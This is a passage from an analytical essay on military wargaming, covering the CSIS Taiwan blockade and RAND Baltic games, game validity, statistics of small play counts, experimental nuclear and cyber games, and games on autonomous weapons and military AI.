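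Heritage and CSIS also asked different questions. Heritage looked at how many options a side with fewer regional weapons has, and CSIS looked at whether more American weapons would stop China from using its own. Both answers could be right, because a larger arsenal might give an American president more options without deterring a Chinese leader who expects to lose power if the invasion fails.

### A blockade, week by week

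China could also try to cut Taiwan off without landing. CSIS played a game about this 26 times, according to its *Report Launch* (2025), the transcript of a July 2025 presentation. Instead of the single base case, the team used a grid. One axis lists how far China goes, from coastguard crews boarding merchant ships to attacks on American bases in Japan. The other lists the response, from a cautious Taiwan acting alone to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. The designers fixed both levels in advance in 19 plays and let the teams choose their own in five. The presenters did not describe the other two.

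Each turn represented a week, and a game usually lasted 20 turns. Three linked models calculated which merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan, and how their cargo affected its economy, especially its electricity supply. The players saw the results and gave orders for the next week.

Before anyone played, the team calculated what would happen if no ship got through. Taiwan would run out of coal in the ninth week, and its electricity would fall to 20 per cent of normal, enough only for emergency services. Food would last longer. The calculation depends only on the size of Taiwan's stocks and how fast it uses them, so a better figure for either would improve the result more than playing the game again.

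The players' decisions determined whether ships reached Taiwan. In one play of the game, China attacked merchant ships offshore while the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys. Commercial captains refused to sail past Japan, so crews moved the cargo onto American and Taiwanese ships, which followed the Japanese islands south and made a short dash to Taiwan. Taiwan's electricity fell to a low of 35 per cent and recovered within the 20 weeks. The United States and Taiwan lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and both sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

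The grid shows what happens if both sides stay at a given level of violence. The five free plays address whether they would stay there. Violence rose to a high level in some of them, while in others the teams found a way to stop.

The grid also leaves out the argument over whether a blockade has begun. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, pointed out at the launch that China regards Taiwan as its own territory and could call its inspections a quarantine, which is not an act of war. Red similarly described its inspections as customs enforcement in the island crisis. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, another research group, doubted that many countries would join a coalition, since having to send ships on a longer route may not seem to threaten their survival. If she is right, the help that Japan gives the convoys in some plays might never come.

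### Sixty hours to Tallinn

RAND's games about the Baltic states came earlier and addressed a simpler question. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, former Soviet republics that are now NATO members, border Russian territory. Between the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2015, RAND's research centre for the US Army ran a series of games about a near-future Russian invasion. Shlapak and Johnson (2016) published the results in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*.

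Experts of many kinds played both sides. Whatever the defenders tried, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga, the Estonian and Latvian capitals, within 60 hours. NATO would then have had only a few options, all bad. Shlapak and Johnson estimated that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured, might prevent such a rapid advance if they were ready to fight when the war began and had enough air and artillery support. That force would not be enough to defend the region for long.

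Changing the players made little difference to this result, partly because the attackers did not have to move fast. Tallinn is about 210 kilometres from the Russian border at Narva, so an army that takes 60 hours to get there averages 3.5 kilometres an hour, slower than a person walks. An army can do that without a brilliant plan if few defenders stand in its way, and the designers set the number of defenders when they wrote the scenario. The result is good evidence about how NATO had placed its forces in 2015, and it would hold even if the combat rules had fairly large errors. The estimate of seven brigades is less certain, because once both sides have tanks on the road, how long the defenders hold depends on the combat rules.

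Critics objected to the scenario and hardly disputed the 60-hour result. Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military, criticised the study in an essay on the website War on the Rocks, and the RAND team replied in June 2016. *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) groups the objections into three. The first was that Russia's use of force against Georgia and Ukraine gave no reason to expect an attack on a NATO member. The second was that stronger defences on the border might provoke the war they were supposed to prevent. The third was that Russia was more likely to seize small pieces of territory, which NATO would find politically hard to respond to, than to drive on the capitals.

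The games began with Russia attacking, so they can't answer the first objection. They do bear on what NATO would lose if Russia attacked, and a government can reasonably pay to guard against an unlikely disaster. The second objection concerns years of peacetime decisions in Moscow, which a game that begins on the day of the invasion leaves out. To study those decisions, a designer would need something closer to *Hedgemony*, in which Russia's player sees NATO's brigades arrive and chooses how to respond.

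Designers could test the third objection with an excursion in which Russian troops seize one border town and stop. NATO's governments, rather than its generals, would then have to agree on whether the town was worth a war. Seven brigades might make such a seizure less tempting, but they would not settle that question. The game would also need a different kind of player and freer adjudication, since there is no record of how thirty or so governments vote in such a crisis.

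RAND's report appeared in February 2016. That July, at their Warsaw summit, NATO's leaders agreed to station a multinational battalion of about a thousand soldiers in each of the three Baltic states and in Poland. The seven brigades in RAND's report would have meant something like twenty battalions. The allies chose a force that could not stop an invasion but would bring many countries into the war from its first day. Governments had been moving towards a deployment since the annexation of Crimea, so we can't tell from the timing how much the game influenced them. The game did give the debate a memorable number, and anyone who thought four battalions were enough had to explain what those battalions would do in the first 60 hours.

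Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a real test of RAND's Baltic results, though a loose one, because the Baltic armies are much smaller than Ukraine's and have less room to retreat. Russian troops reached the outskirts of Kyiv within about two days, which agrees with the speed in RAND's results. But they never took the city, and they withdrew from the area about five weeks later. RAND had measured how long Russian forces would take to reach a capital, which in Ukraine was a poor predictor of who would hold it.

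## What can be inferred from a game

A report on a wargame usually makes one claim about the game, such as that Russian forces reached Tallinn within 60 hours whatever the defenders tried, and another about the world, such as that a real Russian army could do the same. Validity is how far a conclusion drawn from a game holds for the situation the game represents. If validity is low, even an accurate report of the game can mislead readers about the world.

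*Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a short teaching video from the Hoover Institution's PolicyEd, lists what a game needs to answer a question. The players must find it believable enough to act as they would in real life, which social scientists call external validity, and they must resemble the people who would make the real decisions. There must be enough players and plays to rule out a fluke. The scenario and rules must not push players towards a result, which is part of internal validity. The record must show what happened and why. The institution admits that most games fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

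### From the rooms to the report

Suppose the analysts of the island crisis want to report that Blue kept its destroyer with the tankers because it feared looking weak. Blue's two-line order shows that the ship stayed, but not why. An observer heard the forty-minute argument and noted who wanted to recall the ship. A questionnaire that each player fills in alone may show that one of them agreed to leave it there only because he expected to recall it the next day. In the joint debriefing, Red's players may say that they would have answered a withdrawal with an offer of talks.

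All of these sources have weaknesses. Observers write down what strikes them as important, and a full recording may make players speak for the record. By the debriefing everyone knows how the game ended, and people easily come to believe they expected it. Analysts should therefore collect the questionnaires before the teams meet, and give more weight to a reason that appears in the notes, the questionnaires and the debriefing than to one that appears only in the debriefing.

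Rubel recommends treating a game's record as artificial military history and analyzing it the way Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, analyzed real campaigns. The analyst establishes what happened, traces each event to its causes and then judges the decisions.

The comparison with history fails for unexplained victories, because one in a real war may still reflect something about war that historians have not understood, while one in a game may be due only to dice. Rubel describes a class at the Naval War College in which a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet, and a Blue player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Red scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, and it rolled five hits in a row, which happens about three times in ten thousand.

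Rubel argues that a freely adjudicated game can expose a flaw in a plan but cannot show who would win, because the umpires may have chosen results to suit the sponsor's question.

Comparing separate games is even harder. Rubel gives a hypothetical example of two games that both end with several littoral combat ships (small American warships for coastal waters) sunk. One game tested how well the ships could defend themselves. In the other, the umpires sank them on purpose because the sponsor wanted to see how headquarters handled bad news. Only the first game's losses are evidence that the ships are vulnerable, so adding up the losses from both games would be misleading.

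A large military organisation once built a system that gave a finding more weight the more often it turned up in different games. The system mostly recorded what senior experts had said about the games, and since the same experts tended to be invited to one game after another, a single person's opinion could count several times. Rubel would rather combine games the way one combines witnesses' accounts. One game may show that the arrangements for air support are confused, and another that a certain bomb is in short supply, and both findings should be included however often they occur.

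### Players who are not the real deciders

Rubel thinks players are more aggressive than they would be in a real war. Nobody dies in a game, and no captain calls headquarters to protest that his ships are in danger. The game also ends on a known date, so players don't have to deal with the condition of the fleet afterward. Blue teams in Cold War games often lost their amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions.

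This bias can affect a game's findings. In the Naval War College's Global game of 2000, a small cell of experts in the control group played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it for quick decisions. Its fast, bold decisions let the commanders below it strike first and win overwhelmingly. The official report praised fast, networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, considers the leadership cell too unrealistic to support this conclusion.

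Players used nuclear weapons in only a few of the Cold War games whose records survive. By contrast, nuclear use does occur in scenarios that planners write for themselves, although it has not occurred in practice since 1945. To explain this difference between scenarios and practice, Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, points to the political obstacles that the scenarios leave out. A game without a parliament, allies or a frightened public likewise makes force easier to use.

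In American wargames, most of the people who play China's leaders are Americans. The Military Operations Research Society (MORS), a professional body for American military analysts, convened experienced wargamers in 2017 to discuss validity. In the resulting report, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) ask for players who reliably represent the "tastes and beliefs" of the people they play. A retired American officer may know the ranges of Chinese missiles but still have to guess what Chinese leaders would give up for Taiwan.

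An experiment on cyberattacks and nuclear crises gives a small example of how players can misjudge a state's motives. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), teams played the government of an invented country whose neighbour seizes a semi-autonomous region. The players' booklets mentioned in passing that the region had a port, and many teams built their plans around it. The researchers noticed this most in their American players, who struggled to see why a state would fight for such a region unless it held something of strategic value. Beijing's claim to Taiwan rests largely on history and national feeling, so a Red team that thinks as these players did may give up the island more readily than China's leaders would.

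The moves of such a team are still evidence of what American specialists expect Beijing to do. That may be enough for a sponsor studying Washington's own decisions, since an American government would act on the same expectations, but it is not enough for one studying what would deter Beijing. For that, Rubel suggests writing down a set of assumptions about the enemy's leaders, such as who has influence and what each of them fears, and having the players and umpires stay within it. The designers then repeat the game with a different set. The results are conditional ("if the leader expects to lose power, then..."), but readers can see which assumptions they depend on.

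### Three witches and a sponsor who wants an answer

Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, compares a game's director to Macbeth, who is ruined by listening to bad advice. The three witches are the director's superiors, the senior players who lead the cells, and the sponsor. All of them outrank the director, and few are still experts in game design, if they ever were.

Downes-Martin saw two games damaged by changes made during play. In one major game, a superior of the director and the sponsor's representative ordered a design change halfway through, over the director's objections. The analysts lost information the sponsor needed and could no longer compare play before and after the change. In the other, a retired three-star officer leading a cell redesigned the game during play and spoiled the results for the serving four-star officer who had commissioned it.

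He also applies to wargames three conditions that investigators have found in nearly every case of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to repeat an experiment exactly. A sponsor who favours a particular weapon and has a two-year posting can easily meet all three. The MORS group, which Downes-Martin chaired, adds that these conditions only signal a risk and do not prove that anyone has cheated. PolicyEd notes, however, that organisations have changed a game's rules to influence the outcome and have leaked results that helped their cause.

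Downes-Martin's remedy starts with a conversation of about an hour, in which the director asks the sponsor in person what he wants, why he wants it, why he does not already have it and when he leaves his post. Downes-Martin once refused to begin work until he had met the sponsor, whose staff had already explained the main objective to him. The sponsor flatly contradicted them. If a superior later forces a change during play, the director should record the change, its source and its likely effects in the report.

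Under the MORS group's working definition of validity, the sponsor's aims must be suited to a game and drive its design, the staff must run the game as designed, the analysts must report honestly and completely, and the sponsor must accept the game as valid. The group treated utility separately, as people acting on the game in a way that visibly affects national security and participants gaining something from it. Utility can be negative.

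The group called these conditions necessary but insufficient. They describe a well-run project, but a game could satisfy all of them and still use a hit rate that is wrong by half. The sponsor's acceptance is also an odd condition, since a sponsor may accept a game because it flatters him.

The group's work on deception is more useful. It considers the opposite of a valid and useful game to be one that looks valid but leads its sponsor into a bad decision. Half the members therefore worked out how they would build such a game, and then how to prevent one. They recommend an independent board to review the design, rules that allow Blue to lose, and putting the sponsor and other interested officials on the Red team, rather than letting them play Blue or adjudicate. Playing Red gives sponsors a reason to look for faults in their own plans.

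An honest game can produce a warning that nobody wants. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet played through its plan. The umpires restored a carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game, and historians have often treated this as cheating. Rubel defends the umpires because the hit came from a lucky die roll for high-level bombers, which rarely hit ships. He thinks the real failure came when somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were attacking the island. The plan depended on surprise, there was no time to write another, and the staff did not even order more searches in the direction where the American carriers turned out to be waiting. Rubel takes the story from a 1955 memoir by a Japanese naval officer, Mitsuo Fuchida, so it rests on one man's account.

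### Why a few plays prove little

If a design team plays a game three times and China never wins, that does not establish that China cannot win, or that it probably would not. Let *p* be the chance that China wins any one play. If the plays are independent and *p* is the same in each, the chance of no Chinese victory in three plays is (1 − *p*)³. If *p* were 60 per cent, this would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, so China would win none of the three plays about one time in sixteen, despite being more likely than not to win each one.

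Statisticians usually look for the largest *p* that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing nothing. Setting (1 − *p*)³ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3), which is 63 per cent. This is the 95 per cent upper bound. The same formula works for any number of plays:

| Plays in which the outcome never occurred | Its chance could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
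| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The formula assumes that an outcome has the same chance in every play, but most series of games vary the conditions on purpose. CSIS, for example, played 24 games about Taiwan under many different assumptions. If an outcome never occurs in a mixed series of 24 independent plays, 12 per cent is still a limit on its average chance across the versions, but that average depends on how often the designers chose to play each one. An outcome that did not occur in a version played only once could still have a 95 per cent chance in that version.

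Military judgement can sometimes narrow the range of plausible results when there are few plays. China won none of CSIS's three plays of the base case and none of the 18 plays with assumptions more favourable to China. A reader who accepts that China's chance of winning the base case is no higher than in any of those 18 can count all 21 plays, which lowers the upper bound on that chance from 63 to about 13 per cent. That assumption has to rest on military grounds, because there are too few plays to establish it.

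The plays must also be independent, but a Red team that loses its fleet in the first play will avoid that mistake in the second, and the same umpires carry their beliefs from one day to the next. Twenty-four plays by people who learn from each other, under one set of rules, therefore provide less information than twenty-four independent plays would, and nobody can say exactly how much less.

A single play can still be useful, because one occurrence of a surprising event shows that the rules allow it.

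### Games as experiments

Since the late 2010s, some political scientists have tried to answer these objections by running games as experiments. They write versions of a game that differ in one condition and randomly assign each of many groups of players to one version. Some groups will be bolder or cleverer than others, but with enough groups these differences tend to even out between versions. If the results still differ by more than chance would explain, the changed condition is the likely cause.

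Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues write in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that older wargames were often played only once, and that they were built for exploration and might not collect data rigorously. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend games to scholars who study rare events, for which other evidence is hard to find. They argue that games have ecological validity, meaning that the setting resembles the one in which people really decide. People answer surveys alone, but in a game they may sit with colleagues who disagree. Scholars can also test theories on the records of old games instead of building new ones, they point out.

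In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL, an online game, to study low-yield nuclear weapons. Some strategists think a government with these weapons can deter limited attacks more credibly, and others think it will be more tempted to use them. Three players compete on a map of hexagons for five rounds. They score points for building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. In each round they place tokens to show where they may act, lay cards face down and then play some of them. Two players have nuclear weapons. In 209 games these were all high-yield weapons, which destroy six hexagons each. In another 216 games the two nuclear-armed players also had low-yield weapons, which destroy one hexagon each, and weapons that disable buildings with an electromagnetic pulse.

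The smaller weapons made no detectable difference to whether anyone used a nuclear weapon. Reddie and Goldblum report their results as log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of nuclear use. Without the smaller weapons the figure is 0.981, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, which means nuclear use in 73 per cent of games. The smaller weapons add 0.021, which leaves the share at 73 per cent. The standard error is 0.218, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall to about 64 per cent to a rise to about 81. Reddie and Goldblum write that nuclear use "appears more likely" with the smaller weapons, but these figures don't support that claim. With 425 games, the study could not rule out an effect large enough to matter to a defence ministry.

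They also tested whether players saved their nuclear weapons for the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Excluding that round's moves lowers the share of games with nuclear use in the high-yield version from 73 to 61 per cent. About 8 of those 12 points would be expected even if the chance of first use were the same in every round. This is at best weak support for Rubel's complaint that players face no future after the game ends.

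Reddie and Goldblum then put similar choices to 208 people in a survey and got a different result. The share who recommended nuclear use rose from about a third to nearly two-thirds when the smaller weapons were available. (The paper gives the coefficient as 1.316 in a table and 1.136 in the text, probably a slip, but the odds at least triple with either figure.) The survey form may explain part of this effect, because respondents could tick as many options as they liked, and those with the smaller weapons apparently had three nuclear options instead of one. When the researchers counted only each person's first choice, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the game, by contrast, a player had to spend resources to prepare a weapon and had an armed opponent.

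Many scholars expect that a government which fears a cyberattack on its nuclear command system, the network that carries launch orders, will be tempted to fire first. Schneider and colleagues tested this between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and Stanford. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of Our State in a crisis with Other State, the invented rivals from Hoover's facilitator guide. In the first scenario, Other State takes over the disputed region. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons.

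The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Depending on the condition, a team had a cyber weapon that could probably cut Other State off from its nuclear forces, learned that Other State had such a weapon against it, or both, or neither. Each team wrote a plan and ticked its actions on a list of sixteen, and then each player answered a survey alone.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
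|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon and own weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Own weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, the percentages come to about eight attacks among the 50 teams with the cyber weapon and none among the 47 without it. If the weapon made no difference, all eight attacks would come from teams that had it about four times in a thousand. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to about two teams and could easily be chance.

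Fear of being hacked did not lead to first strikes. In the first scenario, most players given only the weakness to hacking said it held them back, often because they doubted that their own weapons would work. The fear created a different danger, because some of these teams gave lower commanders or an automatic system the power to launch so that a cyberattack could not disarm them. Having the cyber weapon made teams confident. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario discussed destroying Other State's nuclear forces, 39 intended to use a cyberattack.

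The researchers made the cyber weapon more powerful than any real one is likely to be, because they reasoned that if even this had no effect, weaker ones would not either. It did have an effect, so the result does not show how a government would treat a weapon it had good reason to doubt.

The two experiments also found very different rates of nuclear use. Players used nuclear weapons in 73 per cent of SIGNAL games, while 9 per cent of teams did so in the worse of Schneider's two scenarios. In SIGNAL a player sits alone at a screen and scores points, and a nuclear weapon is one card among several. Schneider's players played as members of a cabinet, and one reported that his colleagues had "overruled and impeached" him for wanting to use the arsenal. Neither percentage estimates how often a real government would use nuclear weapons. Random assignment is a reason to trust the difference between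 two versions of the same game, but not the rate of nuclear use in either.

It is unclear whether the difference would hold for national leaders. Reddie and Goldblum found that results differed little between games with more and fewer players who had a degree, worked in national security or knew about nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues recruited experienced professionals, and the online players included a former head of state. But neither sample includes enough people who have held the power to launch nuclear weapons to support conclusions about them as a group.

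### Art or science

The dispute over control is older than these experiments. In the 1950s RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each built their own political-military game. Goldhamer and Speier's game came from the social scientists' side. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the two groups disagreed on whether international politics was a science that could be predicted with numbers or an art that depended on intuition and judgement. The mathematicians' approach came to dominate American thinking about the Cold War.

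Designers of military games have mostly seen their work as a craft. In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) complain that "guild-like communities" of wargamers have often resisted the methods of social science. Rubel, a leading member of that community, called in 2006 for an actual guild, because he worried that amateurs and con artists could sell worthless games to sponsors who had no way to recognise them. He wanted common standards and a journal with expert reviewers. Both sides want standards, but experimenters judge a game by how its comparisons are designed, while craftsmen rely on the judgement of experienced peers.

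The best argument for treating wargaming as a craft is that experimental control removes what games are for. To compare 115 teams, Schneider and colleagues had to give them the same crisis and stop after one decision in each scenario. No opponent responded and nobody judged what the plans achieved, so an overconfident team never found out what Other State would have done after the cyberattack. By Perla's definition this is not a wargame, since the players' decisions do not affect later events. Other scholars add that experimental standards cannot explain how some famous games taught something true without a control group. For example, nobody designed Grierson's game to test the shipping schedule, and an experimenter in 1905 would have had no reason to vary it.

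The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* defends experimental games by comparing them to chess, in which strict rules leave room for deep creativity. The comparison only partly answers the objection that rules limit players' creativity, because a chess player can't invent a new piece. SIGNAL's players made and broke alliances and promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but on the map they could take only the actions that the designers had written cards for.

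Schneider and colleagues write that they had not expected players to trust the cyber weapon so much while playing down their own weakness. Just over 30 per cent of the teams that had no cyber weapon in the second scenario still planned a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command system, and many of them made it the centre of their plan. The form probably encouraged this, since it listed such an attack among its sixteen options and had no option for waiting. But the teams also explained their plans in their own words, and these explanations showed how much they relied on a weapon they did not have.

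A single play of an open game can raise a question that an experiment then tests. In the island crisis, Red sent half its missile launchers back to barracks and Blue never heard of it, which raises the question of whether such a gesture calms an opponent who does see it. An experimenter could give many Blue cabinets the same collision and tell a random half of them about the launchers. If 30 per cent of cabinets would recall the destroyer without the news and 50 per cent with it, the experiment would need about 90 cabinets in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. With four players per cabinet, testing this one gesture would take about 720 people, more than Schneider and colleagues recruited in two years.

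## Games about autonomous weapons and AI in command

Games about autonomous weapons and military AI depend more than most on what their designers believe. No navy has used a fleet of long-range submarine drones in combat, and governments keep secret how well their military AI works. When CSIS wrote its rules for missiles, by contrast, it could look up how American cruise missiles had performed in the 1991 Gulf War.

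### Ways to represent a weapon that does not exist yet

The designers of the island crisis could replace Red's coastguard ships with armed drone boats and give each team a capability card describing what the boats can do, such as stay at sea for thirty days and tell a freighter from a warship. Players would plan around the card. If it left out that the boats' cameras don't work in rough seas, nobody would wait for bad weather, and an analyst might conclude that the boats are reliable.

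Many games also need numbers. Suppose the boats check 400 vessels a day, and mistake one in every thousand for an attacker and fire on it. In a two-week crisis they check 5,600 vessels, and the chance that they fire on at least one innocent vessel is 1 − 0.999^5,600, or about 99.6 per cent. If they make the mistake once in 100,000 checks, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The designer's choice of error rate therefore largely determines whether the game will be about an accident.

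RAND researchers faced this problem on a small scale when they added robotic combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop game. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the game's rules and combat statistics, then had an American company fight a Russian one, first without the new technology and then with it. The enemy could exploit the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles much more easily than those of autonomous or crewed ones. That result depends on how the rules treat jamming, since a remotely operated vehicle needs its radio link. The players chose to send the remotely operated vehicles ahead as armed scouts, and often openly as bait.

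Machines also act faster than a game's turns. A turn of the island crisis lasts three days, but two drone boats can exchange fire in seconds, so the control group has to use a rule to resolve the shooting before the players can meet. If each boat fires two shots in reply to every shot, a single shot leads to a total of 127 after six rounds of replies. If it fires one shot in reply to every other shot, the exchange averages about two shots and stops. Machines would escalate faster than people could stop them under the first rule but would barely escalate under the second, and nobody has data from a real exchange to choose between the rules.

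Finally, the designer needs rules for delegating decisions to fire. Players might choose whether a person approves each shot, a person can only call off an attack, or the machine decides alone. The designer must also decide whether the opponent can see this choice. A satellite can photograph a carrier leaving port, but not a change in a drone's software. If the rules make the choice visible anyway, players can use it as a threat.

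### Machine speed

The game behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) was set in a future in which China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and every side has AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the study, describes this scenario in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

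RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, meaning that a side deliberately took a step without foreseeing how the other side would interpret it. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. But the game contained no real autonomous weapons, so the designers or the control group had to decide how the machines would react. The result is evidence that experienced people can agree to rules for machines without foreseeing where those rules lead, which could also happen in a defence ministry. It does not measure how often real systems would behave this way.

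The players' use of the autonomy settings is better evidence, because they came up with it themselves as a way to show resolve. Combined with the speed of the machines, it suggests that a government that gives its drones more freedom in order to look determined also loses some of its ability to stop them. RAND adds that machines will probably be bad at understanding human signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis, but this argument is about the technology and does not depend on the game.

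CSIS doubted that claims about AI and escalation had been properly tested, because they rested on literature reviews, scenarios and games meant to illustrate a point. Its *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) describes an experiment it ran in early 2023 to test them, with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, whose ally, Orange State, has a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups with identical briefings, except that only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its security apparatus.

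Purple escalated over three rounds, from a standoff to missile strikes on Orange's bases and then to attacks on Green's own airfields, satellites and early-warning radars. In the first round, players picked three responses from a menu of 24. In the later rounds, they chose military responses and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from one to six. CSIS calls this a 1.5-sided game, but Markley would call it one-sided because Purple's moves were scripted.

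The two groups did not differ significantly in how aggressively they acted in the first round or in how much nuclear risk they saw. In the third round, the players who did not know Purple's capabilities chose stronger conventional attacks, reasoning that a strong attack would make up for what they did not know and might end the crisis sooner.

With 14 or 15 people in each group, a study will usually miss a difference much smaller than 20 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other making the same choice. The players also discussed the crisis in their rooms, so one persuasive speaker could have changed several answers. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States. The lack of a difference is therefore weak evidence that knowledge of a rival's AI doesn't matter, and the difference in the third round is a reason to run a larger experiment.

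CSIS goes further and concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The design can't support that conclusion because no algorithm acted in the game. Purple followed the same script whether or not the players knew about its AI, and the players assumed that human leaders would stay in charge on both sides. The RAND and CSIS findings don't contradict each other, because RAND asked what happens when machines act before people can, while CSIS asked how people behave when they are unsure about a rival's machines.

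In discussion, some players worried that cutting Purple's communications, a normal first step in modern war, would leave its algorithms working from old data and giving its leaders worse advice. That possibility deserves a separate test.

### When the wreck has no crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew on board, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents differed in other ways too, so they cannot establish that the crew's presence explains the different responses. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) uses an experiment to test whether it matters if an aircraft has a pilot on board.

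Erik Lin-Greenberg recruited national security professionals, gave them a crisis in which an adversary shoots down an American military aircraft, and asked them to plan a response. He repeated the game with different people and randomly varied whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew. He expected less retaliation for a lost drone, reasoning that a government that has lost only a machine has less need to weaken its rival or protect its reputation. He also reasoned that losing a drone makes people less angry, and that angry people take more risks.

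Teams that had lost a drone escalated less, according to the designer's summary in War on the Rocks, and a survey experiment with military officers had similar results. The designer's beliefs about technology matter little here because shooting down a drone is an ordinary event that needs no invented performance figures. Everything else in the scenario stays the same, so the difference in responses comes from the players.

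However, the finding covers only the response to a single incident, and drones may also cause more incidents. Lin-Greenberg cites scholars who argue that leaders send drones on missions for which they would not risk a pilot. Suppose a government retaliates for one in ten lost drones and five in ten lost crewed aircraft. If it loses six drones for every crewed aircraft it would have lost, it will retaliate 0.6 times on average instead of 0.5. His games randomised the loss, so they don't measure how many losses there would be.

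They also concern drones that people fly by remote control. An autonomous drone that shoots first raises a different question, because the anger is then directed at the side that sent it. The RAND game's designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Then the first people died in the game, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". Although her game and Lin-Greenberg's had very different designs, players in both treated human deaths as the important threshold.

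A game by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution looked at how to prevent accidents involving uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), the scenario was a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. An American carrier group was supporting the Philippines against China, and both great powers had deployed many uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, had drafted possible safety rules, ranging from an American statement of good practice to full negotiations with Beijing. Existing agreements either leave out uncrewed craft or require things such craft cannot do, such as posting a lookout.

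The experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refuses or breaks them. Shugart argues that the US would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its drones that way anyway. Breaking Defense gives more weight to another of his points. If Chinese machines behaved dangerously, American ones would at least not add to the confusion, so there would be fewer accidents. Neither argument depends on the game. How many accidents one-sided rules would prevent depends partly on how Chinese machines behave, which the players could only guess.

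### Buying AI for the 2030s

An army decides which of these machines to buy years before a crisis. In July 2019 the Atlantic Council held two games for Army Futures Command, the part of the US Army that plans new equipment. *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames* (Jensen, Watts and colleagues, 2020) describes a modified matrix game in which American teams, a Chinese team and a Russian team planned their investments for 2025 to 2030 and then for 2030 to 2035.

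Each team had a board of technologies, "battle books" describing them, and poker chips that stood for research money. A team could move at most 10 per cent of its expected research budget, a limit meant to imitate the resistance of a large bureaucracy. A panel of experts judged the plans. One American team spent its chips on a "porcupine" strategy for the Baltic states, supplying them with cheap autonomous drones, improvised explosives and easily hidden missiles. Another put its money into networks and AI meant to work faster than people can think, and later took 2.5 billion dollars from maintenance and operations to pay for data infrastructure.

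The Chinese and Russian players mostly declined to compete on those terms. They also invested in missiles and AI, but they responded to American technology mainly with proxy forces, cyber operations, propaganda and Chinese loans abroad, hoping to draw the United States into small, expensive commitments. Jensen and colleagues compare this to the stability–instability paradox, the Cold War idea that rivals who dare not fight a nuclear war may feel freer to fight small ones. The rules did not prescribe this response, but the designers helped bring it about by giving the American teams a list of army purchases and the other teams the resources of a whole state.

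The warnings about AI came from the expert panel, which said that automated networks could give each side a reason to shoot first and that robots fighting robots might make violence easier to start. The panel was commenting on spending plans, and the teams never fought a war with what they had bought, so the game tested neither warning. The American, Chinese and Russian teams were all content with their results, and Jensen and colleagues admit that tougher adjudication might have exposed the weaknesses in the teams' plans. The Russian players did say that they would attack America's new long-range missiles early in a crisis because the missiles threatened Russia's nuclear forces, but this fear came from the missiles' range and did not involve AI.

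### Submarine drones around Taiwan

Aquatic Tiger, a two-day game that the Atlantic Council held in November 2025, included future weapons in its simulated war. The report *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) lists the game's assumptions about its underwater drones. AI controls them, crews can launch them from the back of a truck, and they can carry sensors, mine-clearing gear or explosives. Because they stay underwater and out of contact, they follow a plan that people load beforehand.

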